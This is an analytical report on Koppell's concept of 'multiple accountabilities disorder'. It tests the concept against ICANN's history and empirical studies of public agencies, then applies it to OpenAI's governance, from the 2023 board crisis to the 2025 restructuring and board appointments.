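# Koppell's "multiple accountabilities disorder" and AI developers that answer to many overseers

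## What did Koppell find wrong at ICANN?

Multiple accountabilities disorder (MAD) is a term from public administration. An organization has the disorder when its overseers, the people and bodies it answers to, have different ideas of what accountability means, and it swings between those ideas without satisfying any of them. Jonathan Koppell, a political scientist then at the Yale School of Management, introduced the term in 2005. His example was ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a private nonprofit that manages the internet's address directory.

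OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, now face a similar mix of overseers: investors, governments, the public, and bodies that guard a public mission. Koppell made the diagnosis long before either company existed. Whether it fits them depends on exactly what it claims and how well it fits ICANN.

### Five meanings of one word

Koppell's earlier work concerned hybrid organizations, which combine public purposes with private or commercial ones. The book *The Politics of Quasi-Government* examined what happens when a state hands some of its functions to government corporations, or to privately owned companies that it charters for a public task. Koppell (2005), in the *Public Administration Review* article *Pathologies of Accountability*, begins by noting that everyone wants organizations to be accountable but people mean different things by the word. President George W. Bush, for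 example, had demanded accountability from both elementary schools and countries that support terrorism. Scholars also used the word inconsistently, to mean bureaucratic control, openness, obedience to the law or attention to what the public wants.

Many researchers prefer a narrower definition. Schillemans and Bovens, in *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, treat accountability as a relationship in which an organization must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and perhaps impose consequences. They count Koppell among the writers who use the word more broadly, for a standard of good behavior. Koppell's article separates five "dimensions" of accountability instead of trying to replace these usages with a single definition. Each dimension can be put as a different question about an organization. Williams and Taylor (2012), in *Resolving Accountability Ambiguity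 in Nonprofit Organizations*, later worked out who answers to whom under each.

| Dimension | Question | Whom the organization answers to, according to Williams and Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Did it reveal the facts about its performance? | Everyone around it |
| Liability | Did it face consequences for its performance? | Citizens, by way of performance standards |
| Controllability | Did it do what its principal (the overseer entitled to direct it) wanted? | A political body, by way of the agency's head |
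| Responsibility | Did it follow the rules? | Professional peers and citizens, by way of norms of behavior |
| Responsiveness | Did it meet the needs or demands of those it serves? | Citizens directly |

Suppose a city council tells its transit agency to close a night bus line that few people ride. The agency publishes the passenger counts, gives the notice that the law requires and closes the line. It has been open about the facts, followed the rules and done what the council wanted. But the hospital cleaners who used the bus now have no way home, so the agency fails on responsiveness. It also fails on liability if passengers had left because managers repeatedly mismanaged the timetable and faced no consequences. Keeping the bus running would have served the cleaners but defied the council. Whichever the agency chose, either the council or the cleaners could reasonably call it unaccountable.

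Real officials get caught in the same way. Romzek (2014), a scholar of public administration, recalled a city administrator who received an award from a professional association at a luncheon and was fired by the city commission that evening.

### How the disorder works

Koppell's argument begins with overseers who hold different ideas of accountability, such as one who expects obedience and another who expects service. Their disagreement can stay hidden because they all use the same word. The organization's leaders try to meet both expectations, but no single decision can do that, so they alternate. In a passage that Schillemans and Bovens reproduce, Koppell describes an organization that sometimes stresses its principals' directives and at other times concentrates on its "customers". Each shift disappoints somebody, and in the long run overseers and constituents are all unhappy and the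 organization struggles, "pleasing no one while trying to please everyone". Koppell notes the irony that such an organization may fail at accountability in every sense of the word.

On this account, the damage comes from conflicting demands rather than the number of overseers. A single legislature might cause it by wanting both strict obedience and happy customers, but ten overseers who all wanted obedience to the same rules would not.

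Four signs follow from the mechanism, and an outsider could look for them in any organization. The checklist is an inference from Koppell's argument, not Koppell's own:

1. **Conflicting demands.** Overseers ask for things that the organization cannot deliver together.
2. **Swings in conduct.** The organization acts on one idea of accountability, then on another, and back again.
3. **Dissatisfaction on every side.** Even the overseers who recently got their way are unhappy.
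4. **Impaired performance.** The organization does its actual job worse, by some measure other than its overseers' complaints.

Many healthy organizations would show the first and third signs, because people with opposed interests are seldom content with the same institution. The swings distinguish Koppell's disorder from an ordinary compromise. The last sign needs evidence other than the complaints, which would otherwise be counted twice.

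Melvin Dubnick, a former managing editor of the journal that published Koppell's article, responded the same month on a blog. In *On the work of "gatekeepers"*, Dubnick (2005) praised the choice of ICANN as a case but complained that Koppell had overlooked a large existing literature on the same problem, and had assumed that conflicting expectations cause harm without showing it. Dubnick argued that public bodies always face ambiguous concepts and conflicting expectations, so nobody should take for granted that such conflict is a dysfunction. In the approach that Romzek and Dubnick had developed, accountability exists to manage conflicting expectations.

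The second complaint is reasonable, because a case study of one troubled organization cannot show that conflict usually causes trouble. Later researchers have tested that on larger groups of organizations. But Dubnick's own earlier research partly supports Koppell. According to Williams and Taylor's summary, Romzek and Dubnick studied NASA after the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* and found that pursuing political accountability had distracted the agency from professional accountability. Conflict between kinds of accountability may therefore be normal and still sometimes do serious harm.

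### ICANN and the people it had to please

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address computers use to find one another. The root, at the top of the system, is the master list of endings such as .com and .org. For many years Jon Postel, an engineer at the University of Southern California, looked after the system with a very small staff. *The End of the Experiment* (Palfrey, 2004) describes how the job outgrew that arrangement as the internet spread. Disputes broke out among the engineers, the US government and Network Solutions, the company that held the contract for .com.

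The Clinton administration considered taking over the system but decided to let the private sector lead. ICANN was founded in 1998 as a California nonprofit corporation, under a memorandum of understanding with the US Department of Commerce. Its founders wanted a private company that would also make decisions openly and represent internet users worldwide. Palfrey judges that these principles proved mutually exclusive. ICANN became part corporation, part engineers' standards body and part government agency, which Palfrey attributes more to historical accident than to planning.

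Each group that dealt with ICANN could see it as the kind of institution that group preferred. Registries (the companies that run endings such as .com) and registrars (which sell names to the public) could not exist without contracts with it. Trademark owners wanted protection against strangers who registered their brands. Other governments disliked having a global resource depend on one country's permission. By 2003, Brazil, India, South Africa, China and Saudi Arabia were among those pressing for the United Nations to step in. Activists and many ordinary users wanted a vote.

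During the founding negotiations, the Commerce Department had insisted that ICANN develop a membership to elect half its board, though the people incorporating it were hostile to the idea. In October 2000 ICANN held an online election for five of its nineteen directors, open to anyone with internet access who had signed up in time. Some 158,000 people signed up, 76,000 completed the registration and 34,035 cast valid ballots. More than half of those ballots came from Asia and the Pacific, and only 130 from Africa. Fewer than one in ten thousand of the world's internet users took part. Two of the winners, Karl Auerbach in North America and Andy Mueller-Maguhn in Europe, were already outspoken critics of ICANN's management.

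ICANN described the election inconsistently. Its website advertised "a historic first", but its chief executive, Mike Roberts, told a board meeting that people were mistaken to call it a global election, since ICANN was "a small company with a limited mission". Roberts's view prevailed. His successor, Stuart Lynn, proposed a sweeping reform in February 2002, and new bylaws that December replaced the elections with an advisory committee for users and a nominating committee.

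In his article on these first four years, Koppell concludes that conflicting expectations about accountability had made it harder for ICANN's leaders to run the organization.

### ICANN on the five tests

Palfrey's research and *ICANN, Inc.*, a critical study by Mueller, van Eeten, Klein and colleagues (2009), provide enough evidence to assess ICANN on each of the five questions. Koppell did not produce the scores based on this evidence.

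ICANN does best on transparency. Mueller and colleagues, who otherwise criticize it severely, say it is very open with information and that its staff and board are very accessible. Palfrey is less impressed, because ICANN's structure was so complicated that few outsiders could work out how to contribute to a decision. The way many of the first directors got their seats is still unclear.

ICANN does badly on liability. As the Technology Policy Institute (2014) pointed out, it has no shareholders, members or donors, and its customers cannot go elsewhere because it has a monopoly. An aggrieved party could ask for an independent review, but the outcome did not bind the board. By 2009 only one company had used the procedure, and its owner put the cost at $5 million.

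Controllability depends on who counts as ICANN's principal. The US government had leverage because ICANN needed it to extend their agreement, and Mueller and colleagues credit American intervention with blocking a proposed .xxx domain. Other governments had limited but growing influence. Users initially held five of the nineteen board seats but later lost them all.

It is hard to judge ICANN on whether it followed its rules, because it could easily comply with rules it was free to rewrite. Its board could amend the bylaws almost at will and did so at least twice a year for a decade. Palfrey considers ICANN a failure when measured against its founding principles of openness and representation. It also responded poorly, at least to ordinary users. Thousands of them sent comments or attended meetings, but Palfrey found that their participation seemed to affect few important decisions.

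Two of the four signs are clear at ICANN. Its overseers made conflicting demands, and members of Congress, foreign governments, scholars and users all complained. ICANN also showed the swing, moving toward the voters in 2000 and away from them in 2002, though one reversal is weak evidence of a pattern.

Koppell's diagnosis is weakest on performance. An attack in October 2002 cut seven of the thirteen root servers off from the rest of the internet, and congressional auditors criticized ICANN's progress on security. But Palfrey says ICANN's handling of its core mission had usually caused little controversy. Most disputes were about who should make decisions and how. The directory kept working, and ICANN's main problem in those years was that it had too little legitimacy.

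### Too many masters, or none with any power?

Mueller and colleagues explain the same turmoil differently. They cite Koppell and Palfrey for the view that ICANN's odd mixture of forms causes its problems. They accept that the mixture exists but see "a method to the madness". They argue that ICANN is first of all a private corporation and, like other corporations, wants to survive and to be left alone.

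Mueller and colleagues distinguish four ways in which people can hold an organization to account. People can vote its leaders in or out (direct accountability), take their business elsewhere (exit), have an independent authority overrule or punish it (external accountability), or speak up and hope that somebody listens (voice). Companies usually face the first three and can neglect the fourth. ICANN, by contrast, had no voting members, no competitors and only weak external supervision, but it offered the public more chances to comment than many governments do. Those comments guaranteed nothing, because the board was free to ignore them. Mueller and colleagues conclude that participation at ICANN had become a substitute for accountability, though they do not suggest that anyone planned it as a deception.

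They cite three reforms as evidence. The first came in 2002, when ICANN replaced elections potentially open to every internet user with a fifteen-member advisory committee and a nominating committee of about two dozen insiders.

The second concerned the council that drafts policy for domain endings such as .com. Consultants from the London School of Economics recommended a fairer balance of votes because three business constituencies with nearly identical interests voted as a bloc more than 90% of the time. The board adopted a plan that gave noncommercial users six seats. In July 2009, after business groups protested, the board let those users elect only three and filled the other three itself. Mueller and colleagues report that board members privately admitted doing this to calm the trademark lobby, a claim that outsiders cannot check.

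The third reform came two months later, when a document called the Affirmation of Commitments replaced the agreement under which the Commerce Department had supervised ICANN. It set up periodic reviews in place of supervision. ICANN's leaders helped choose the review panels, and the board did not have to follow the panels' recommendations.

Koppell's mechanism predicts that an organization will swing back and forth between its overseers. Mueller and colleagues instead describe ICANN as moving steadily toward independence, and the evidence from 2002 to 2009 favors their account. Schillemans and Bovens include this outcome, which they call "loss of control", in their list of the problems that writers expect from multiple accountability. It is the reverse of Koppell's disorder, because the overseers' demands cancel out and the organization gains room to do as it likes.

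The two readings also call for different remedies. Another powerful overseer with its own idea of accountability would have made things worse if ICANN suffered from contradictory expectations, but ICANN needed a powerful overseer if its problem was that the existing ones could not enforce anything. Mueller and colleagues recommended a return to membership, a stronger review process and a way to recall directors. In a later dispute, NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, similarly argued that the problem was the lack of a consistent way for stakeholders to challenge ICANN's decisions, not the number of stakeholders.

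Both readings can be true, each of a different period. Before 2002 ICANN's leaders tried to satisfy incompatible expectations, and the elections were their most expensive attempt. Afterwards they seem to have lived with the conflict by listening to everybody but making the decisions themselves.

### After 2005

Palfrey had warned that ICANN might go down as "a case study in organizational self-destruction". ICANN survived, but Gunnarson (2010), in *A Fresh Start for ICANN*, found that it still earned low marks for accountability, transparency and legitimacy twelve years after its creation. Koppell (2010), in *World Rule*, applied the five concepts to twenty-five global governance organizations, from the World Trade Organization to the Forest Stewardship Council.

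ICANN's last formal tie to the US government was a contract for managing the root. In March 2014, the Commerce Department announced that it did not intend to renew the contract (Rosenzweig, Schaefer and Gattuso, 2014, *The Internet and ICANN Accountability*). The department said any replacement had to preserve shared decision-making among companies, governments, engineers and users, and keep the system free, secure and stable. The Technology Policy Institute objected that the power to withhold the contract had been an important outside check on ICANN.

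When US oversight ended on October 1, 2016, new bylaws allowed ICANN's constituent groups to remove directors. This restored some of the direct accountability lost when the elections ended in 2002. Auerbach (2022) still complained in *ICANN Accountability Mechanisms*, a message to an ICANN mailing list, that the same conversations kept recurring and that ICANN kept ignoring them.

Koppell predicted that an organization with the disorder would struggle, not collapse, so ICANN's survival does not refute his diagnosis, though it does count against his claim about performance. Even Thomas Lenard and Lawrence White, who worried that ICANN would lose its external accountability in the handover, granted in an opinion piece that it had made "no major missteps" in sixteen years (quoted in Crocker, *ICANN Chair Responds to TPI's ICANN Accountability Concerns*). But ICANN could displease everyone for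 years because those who depended on it had nowhere else to go, an advantage few organizations share. Its survival is therefore poor evidence about organizations whose funders, staff and customers can leave.

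## Does answering to many overseers usually harm an organization?

Long before Koppell studied ICANN, people suspected that having many overseers causes trouble. The international relations scholar Robert Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, traces the idea to Woodrow Wilson, who argued in the 1880s that dividing power makes it less responsible. A single chain of command lets everyone see whom to blame. Herbert Simon pointed out a drawback of this arrangement in 1948. If a school's bookkeepers take orders only from the school, a central accounting department cannot correct them. Despite Wilson's concern, most public bodies now have several overseers.

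### Many overseers, but not always a conflict

An organization has multiple accountability when it answers to more than one overseer, and conflicting accountability when their demands are incompatible. A restaurant that answers to a health inspector and a tax office has multiple accountability but not conflicting accountability. A clinic has both if its regulator wants longer appointments and its funder wants shorter ones.

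Researchers often treated the two as the same thing until Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021) measured them separately in *Conflictual Accountability*. In 2017 they sent a survey to the chief executives of 1,096 government agencies in Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The agencies did work such as paying benefits or regulating financial markets, with some independence from ministers. They received 496 complete responses, a response rate of 45% overall but only 28% in the UK.

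Each chief picked the agency's most important task, rated how much each of 18 kinds of overseer mattered for it, and said whether the relevant ones held similar or different views. Nearly all the chiefs reported many overseers, with the parent ministry the most important, although the researchers had expected some to report only a few. Slightly more than half said their overseers broadly agreed, and the rest described conflict. Chiefs of regulators and large agencies were more likely to report conflict.

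About half of these agencies lacked even the first condition for Koppell's problem, so counting an organization's overseers is a poor way to find out whether it has that problem.

### What leaders do when their overseers disagree

Schillemans and colleagues then compared the two groups of chiefs. Where chiefs reported conflict, ministries sent more senior people to formal meetings and asked for information more often. These chiefs also met outside groups more often and cared more about understanding every side of an issue before deciding.

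The researchers see some maneuvering in this, with the ministry tightening its control while the chief looks for allies elsewhere. But they also think decisions improve when both sides gather more information. That is plausible, although nobody measured the quality of the decisions.

The differences were consistent but small. The study's overall effect size, partial eta squared, was 0.043. This means that conflict accounted for about 4% of the variation in the four outcomes, after setting aside what the other factors in the analysis explained. (The test statistic reported beside it implies about 6%, which is still modest.)

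The survey also cannot show that conflict caused the differences. Frequent meetings might make a chief more aware of disagreements, or a politically sensitive task might produce both the disagreements and the meetings. The chiefs gave all the answers, including those about how ministries behaved.

The survey also did not measure performance, so it could not test whether conflict makes organizations fail. People answered the questionnaire only once, so it could not detect an organization swinging from one idea of accountability to another. It shows that many agencies with conflicting overseers have busier leaders, which is a much milder problem than the disorder Koppell describes.

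Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, ran an experiment with 270 Dutch regulators to separate the effect of having several overseers from the effect of conflicting demands, which can also come from a single overseer. The regulators responded to vignettes, short descriptions of realistic situations whose details the researchers varied. Both factors affected how likely the regulators were to seek help and to procrastinate, but conflicting demands had the stronger effect.

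This supports Koppell's view that the conflict matters more than the number of overseers, though the number had some effect too. Procrastination is closer to the harm he had in mind than extra meetings are, although putting off a decision is different from reversing it. But the participants were individuals responding to a described situation. In an organization, colleagues, procedures and deadlines may correct one person's delay or make it worse.

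### Why it helps to know who comes first

Dutch governments created something close to a field test of adding an overseer. From the late 1980s, they gave a number of large agencies supervisory boards modeled on those of private companies, while the ministries kept their own powers. The ministry appointed the board's members, but the members were not allowed to take instructions from anyone.

Schillemans and Bovens examined five of these agencies: the forest service, the land registry, the vaccine institute and two social security agencies. The smallest had about 400 employees and the largest almost 20,000. Their evidence included minutes, reports and letters to parliament. The wider project involved about 90 interviews with managers, board members and ministry officials.

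The second overseer cost little money. Fees came to around €100,000 a year, less than a sixth of the executives' salaries. The larger burden was on senior managers' time, since only they could deal with the board. One official complained that staff at headquarters saw some documents three times, in different forms for different readers.

Agencies and boards also blamed ministries for complicated laws and budget cuts, and ministries sometimes blamed boards when a policy went wrong. In one case a ministry told parliament that the board should have done its work better. A ministry official later admitted that this was "really untrue".

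But Schillemans and Bovens found no case of MAD. Boards usually took the agency's side against the ministry, but the ministry won every dispute that the researchers found. One agency felt that its ministry was forcing it into a risky investment. The board, which had to approve the investment, strongly opposed it but eventually gave its formal approval. Schillemans and Bovens credit the fact that everyone knew the ministry was the stronger overseer.

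Their finding is limited by more than the small number of agencies. The boards mostly judged each agency against its own plans, so they rarely made demands that its managers disliked. The researchers also looked for MAD mainly as paralysis, where decisions are blocked because no option satisfies everyone, whereas Koppell described alternation. Still, an agency has little reason to alternate if its ministry always wins. The Dutch cases are good evidence that a second, weaker overseer does little harm, but not as good evidence about the effect of two strong ones.

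Officials also rank their overseers. Accountable Governance, a Dutch-led research project, ran an experiment in which public decision-makers in the UK and the Netherlands had to put one legitimate demand ahead of others. Their choice depended most on the consequences they expected. According to Flinders's *Loss of Balance?* (2023), officials put avoiding penalties first, but they also favored overseers whom they considered knowledgeable and had enjoyed working with.

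Such a ranking may change with the subject. *When do bureaucrats respond to external demands?*, a 2023 article in *Public Administration Review*, reports that a demand's authority depends on who makes it and what kind of demand it is. Bad press made officials more responsive to technical and moral demands, but not to demands about performance or legal procedure. An organization could therefore usually know whom to obey but still be stuck when a decision falls within two overseers' areas of authority.

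### Playing overseers against each other

Having many overseers can also mean weak control, and Keohane suggested that leaders might arrange this on purpose. In a democracy, leaders can hardly declare that they answer to nobody. In a passage that Schillemans and Bovens quote, Keohane says it may be cleverer to "multiply the number of principals to whom one is responsible", so that accountability weakens in practice.

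The leaders can then take each issue to whichever overseer is most sympathetic, or use one overseer's demands as a reason to refuse another's. Traces of this appeared in the Netherlands, where one ministry official described the boards as part of the agencies' lobby. The tactic worked only as long as the ministry tolerated it.

The United Nations had no such dominant overseer. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, describes a secretariat supervised by many states, most of which had little financial stake in its efficiency. Many had an interest in getting their own nationals hired, even incompetent ones. These interests led them to overlook irregularities and even corruption, and Keohane cites the scandals over the UN's oil-for-food program as a sign of how weak this supervision was.

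Oversight can also become symbolic, when an organization reports to a body that has no influence over it. Keohane's 2003 article gives the extreme example of Stalin. He was formally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, but any member who demanded an explanation from him would soon have been killed.

Milder cases are harder to recognize because the procedures look much the same. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that giving information, debating it and facing consequences need not occur together. An organization might send its overseer reports and discuss them every quarter without ever changing a decision.

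The Dutch boards came close to this. Nearly everyone Schillemans and Bovens interviewed called them influential, but people struggled to give examples. This may be because good advice that comes early leaves few traces. Schillemans and Bovens thought it too harsh to call the boards merely symbolic, but warned that a board risks becoming so if a ministry can always overrule it. So the clear ranking that protected the agencies from MAD also made the second overseer easy to ignore.

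Both failures harm the people who were relying on the oversight, but they may cause little trouble for the organization or its leaders.

### The case for overlap

In this literature, redundancy means overlap between overseers, so that one may catch what another misses. Its best-known defender, the political scientist Martin Landau, argued in 1969 that a reliable system could be built from unreliable parts if the parts are independent and can make up for one another's failures.

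Suppose that each of *n* overseers has the same probability *p* of noticing a fault, and that whether one notices has no bearing on whether the others do. All of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 0.7, the results are:

| Independent overseers | Chance that all miss the fault | Chance that at least one notices |
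|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.992 |

Each new overseer cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. Landau meant this when he wrote that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring geometric increases in reliability, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022). Seven overseers who each notice only 30% of faults would together catch about 92%, slightly more than two who each notice 70%.

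The weak point of this argument is its assumption that overseers judge independently. If two overseers always make the same judgment, the chance stays at 0.7. If the second copies the first half the time and judges independently otherwise, the chance is about 0.8. Overseers may share an auditor, a set of documents or a blind spot without realizing it. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Farnam Street quotes on guarding nuclear sites, warns that components designed to be independent may not be, and that adding more can even create a fault that disables all of them.

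Overlapping oversight also produces more false alarms. If each overseer wrongly objects to 10% of sound decisions, at least one of two independent overseers will object to 19% of them. According to Flinders, the psychologist Philip Tetlock replied to one of Flinders's earlier articles by arguing that overseers have little reason to limit their scrutiny, because most of the burden falls on the people they oversee.

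Overseers may also notice a fault without being able to get it corrected. Suppose two overseers together notice 91% of faults but can get only half of those fixed, so they correct about 46% of all faults. A single overseer who notices 70% and can always force a correction does much better, because all 70% get fixed.

Evidence from real agencies favors having several overseers, but it is thin. *Redundant Accountability* (2010), a study of nine Dutch agencies, concludes that overlap had drawbacks but made it more likely that somebody would discover unwanted behavior. Ministry officials told Schillemans and Bovens that they used the boards as an early warning system and would take a negative opinion from one very seriously. These reports come from people inside the system, and nobody counted how many faults each overseer caught.

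Another argument for overlap is that it makes an organization attend to more than one value. Parliament had told the Dutch forest service to leave one nature reserve free of human intervention, and cattle and wild horses died there in cold winters. The minister wanted to know why the animals were dying. The board accepted the policy but pressed the service to explain it better to the public. The service could answer the minister and also explain the policy better, and each overseer raised a concern the other had neglected.

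*Incorporating Public Values Through Multiple Accountability*, a case study of the Dutch National Health Care Institute, describes a similar trade-off in a dispute over emergency care standards. Answering to several overseers made the institute less efficient but helped it deal with conflicting public values.

### When is the disorder likely?

No study published between 2023 and 2026 seems to have tested Koppell's diagnosis directly. The closest recent evidence is a 2022 study of Nanjing, China, by Li, Qin and Koppenjan, which Flinders reviews. The city invited ten thousand citizens to judge officials who already answered to their political superiors. Li and colleagues report that mixing the two kinds of accountability produced MAD at first, but that over time the city adjusted the system until the two worked better together. Conflict that looks like a disorder may therefore be temporary,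 at least where somebody has the authority to change the system.

MAD is also only one way oversight can go wrong. Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, list four features of "accountability overload": heavy demands on time, many contradictory criteria, standards far beyond good practice, and standards that encourage people to game them. Only the contradictory criteria point to Koppell's disorder. An agency that has to file too many reports, but whose overseers want consistent things, has a different problem, and merging some of the reports might solve it.

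When demands do conflict, the outcome seems to depend on who can impose consequences. The following table is this report's inference from these studies and ICANN's history, and none of the researchers proposes it.

| Who can impose serious consequences? | Likely result of conflicting demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer far more than the rest | The strongest overseer wins, and the others risk becoming symbolic | Dutch agencies |
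| Two or more, about equally | The organization alternates or stalls, as Koppell described | Nanjing at first |
| Nobody, or nobody who cares to | The organization does as it likes | ICANN after 2002, on its critics' account |

Equally powerful overseers harm an organization only if their demands bear on the same decisions, because an organization can satisfy two strong overseers who care about different things. The conflict must also last, with no court, legislature or agreed procedure to settle it. The organization must then choose between its overseers repeatedly, and whichever one loses can punish it.

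## Does OpenAI's history fit the diagnosis?

OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would benefit all of humanity. The company has since raised billions of dollars from investors who hope for a return. The mission can easily conflict with earning that return, so OpenAI is a natural candidate for Koppell's disorder. No published study appears to have applied the diagnosis to OpenAI by name, so any comparison is an inference from Koppell's argument.

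### Who could hold OpenAI to account

OpenAI began as a charity funded by donations, and its board's legal duty was to the charity's purpose. Usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce such a duty, according to the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025).

Donations could not pay for competitive research, so in 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors agreed to profits of at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI advised them on its website to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation". Employees moved to the new company and received shares in it. Microsoft invested $10 billion in early 2023, apparently in part as credit for cloud computing.

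These deals gave Microsoft and the employees a power that the company's legal documents did not mention. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if it lost access to Microsoft's servers. Skilled AI researchers could easily find other jobs.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests, the interests of others the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

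| Period | Formal authority | Practical leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, from 2015 | The board could replace the leaders, and attorneys general could sue | Donors could stop giving |
| Capped-profit company, from 2019 | The same board and attorneys general | Microsoft could withhold computing power, employees could leave, and investors could refuse new money |
| PBC, from 2025 | The foundation appoints the company's directors, its safety committee can halt releases, and attorneys general supervise both | Much as before, though OpenAI can now buy computing power elsewhere more freely |

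### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* quotes the board's explanation that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their work. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day. The directors also appealed to OpenAI's mission in a statement that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Replaces Sam Altman as CEO* reproduces.

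Employees threatened to quit en masse and join Microsoft, which promised them all jobs and played a central role in negotiating Altman's return. Outside investors began to withdraw from deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, and their successors came mainly from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

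Nobody involved used Koppell's terms, but his five dimensions fit the dispute fairly well. The board's complaint about candor concerned both transparency and controllability, because directors cannot direct a chief executive who keeps things from them. Their appeal to the mission invoked responsibility, in the sense of following the organization's founding rules. Employees and Microsoft in effect demanded responsiveness to their own needs, although OpenAI's founders had set it up to serve humanity rather than its staff or suppliers. The investors came closest to liability because they threatened a financial penalty, but they were probably protecting their money rather than making an argument about accountability.

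The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI, unlike ICANN, depended on people who could leave within days. Had the staff gone to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company with little means of pursuing its mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the directors had to give in or risk destroying the enterprise. The chapter presents this account as speculation, and employees may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at how little the board had explained. But they had a lot of money at stake. In February 2024, employees sold shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

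The fight over Altman was a severe conflict between overseers, but it does not look much like MAD, because the directors chose one idea of accountability and kept to it rather than alternating between several. Their defeat showed whose demands came first in a crisis, regardless of the legal documents. It also put the board at risk of becoming symbolic, like the weaker overseers of the Dutch agencies.

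### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's first plan for the restructuring would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, also reviewed the plan, and in April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) complained of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. But under pressure from the two attorneys general, OpenAI had to revise its plan and keep the nonprofit in control.

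The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The main ones are:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Neither document says that it is the only party able to remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
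- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not join the company's board but may attend all its meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve on the foundation's board only.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a cut in its own right to appoint directors.
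- The company must publish a report every year on its progress toward the mission.

The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the right to appoint directors regardless of how much of the company the foundation owns. It owns 26%, slightly less than the 27% that Microsoft holds according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft.

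The rule on safety decisions is an attempt to rank OpenAI's overseers in advance. If it works, directors facing a dangerous but profitable model have no conflict to resolve, because they may not consider the profit. In all other decisions, they must still balance the mission against stockholders' interests, so it matters a lot which decisions count as safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security". It asks, for example, whether the safety committee had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

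### Can a board oversee itself?

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the governance of mission-driven organizations at Tufts University, raised a more basic objection in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026). The foundation and the company had the same directors, with one exception. He considers this a conflict of interest and asks, "how can the board oversee itself?" He wants OpenAI and both attorneys general to explain publicly how the arrangement protects the public.

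The argument for redundancy supports Ebrahim, because two boards with the same members do not judge independently. The California agreement requires annual training to remind directors who sit on both boards that their duty is to the mission. But the company's own chief compliance officer provides the training, with outside lawyers.

The foundation also has a financial interest in the company. Not For Private Gain puts the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which it can spend on charity only if the company stays valuable, so even directors who cared only about the foundation would have a reason to want profits.

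Overlap has some advantages, however. The board that dismissed Altman may have misjudged the staff because it was so far from the daily work. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on foundation-owned companies, which found that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps to protect the mission, but that these companies also do well when the directors see themselves as "virtual owners".

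OpenAI does not seem to have answered Ebrahim directly. It generally replies that the foundation controls the company and that the safety committee belongs to the foundation. Some evidence for this comes from Kolter, the one director who sat only on the foundation's board. He testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, that its questions had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony weakens an earlier criticism by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter's account leaves out which models the committee delayed and why.

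By September 2026, OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the safety committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff.

The OpenAI Foundation later appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, to its board and the safety committee. He has only a nonvoting observer's seat at the company, so he appears to be the second foundation-only director that the states had required. When it announced the appointment, the foundation partly conceded Ebrahim's point by arguing that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" make its governance stronger. His objection still applies fully to ordinary business decisions, where nearly everyone who supervises the company also helps to run it.

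### What the Musk verdict left open

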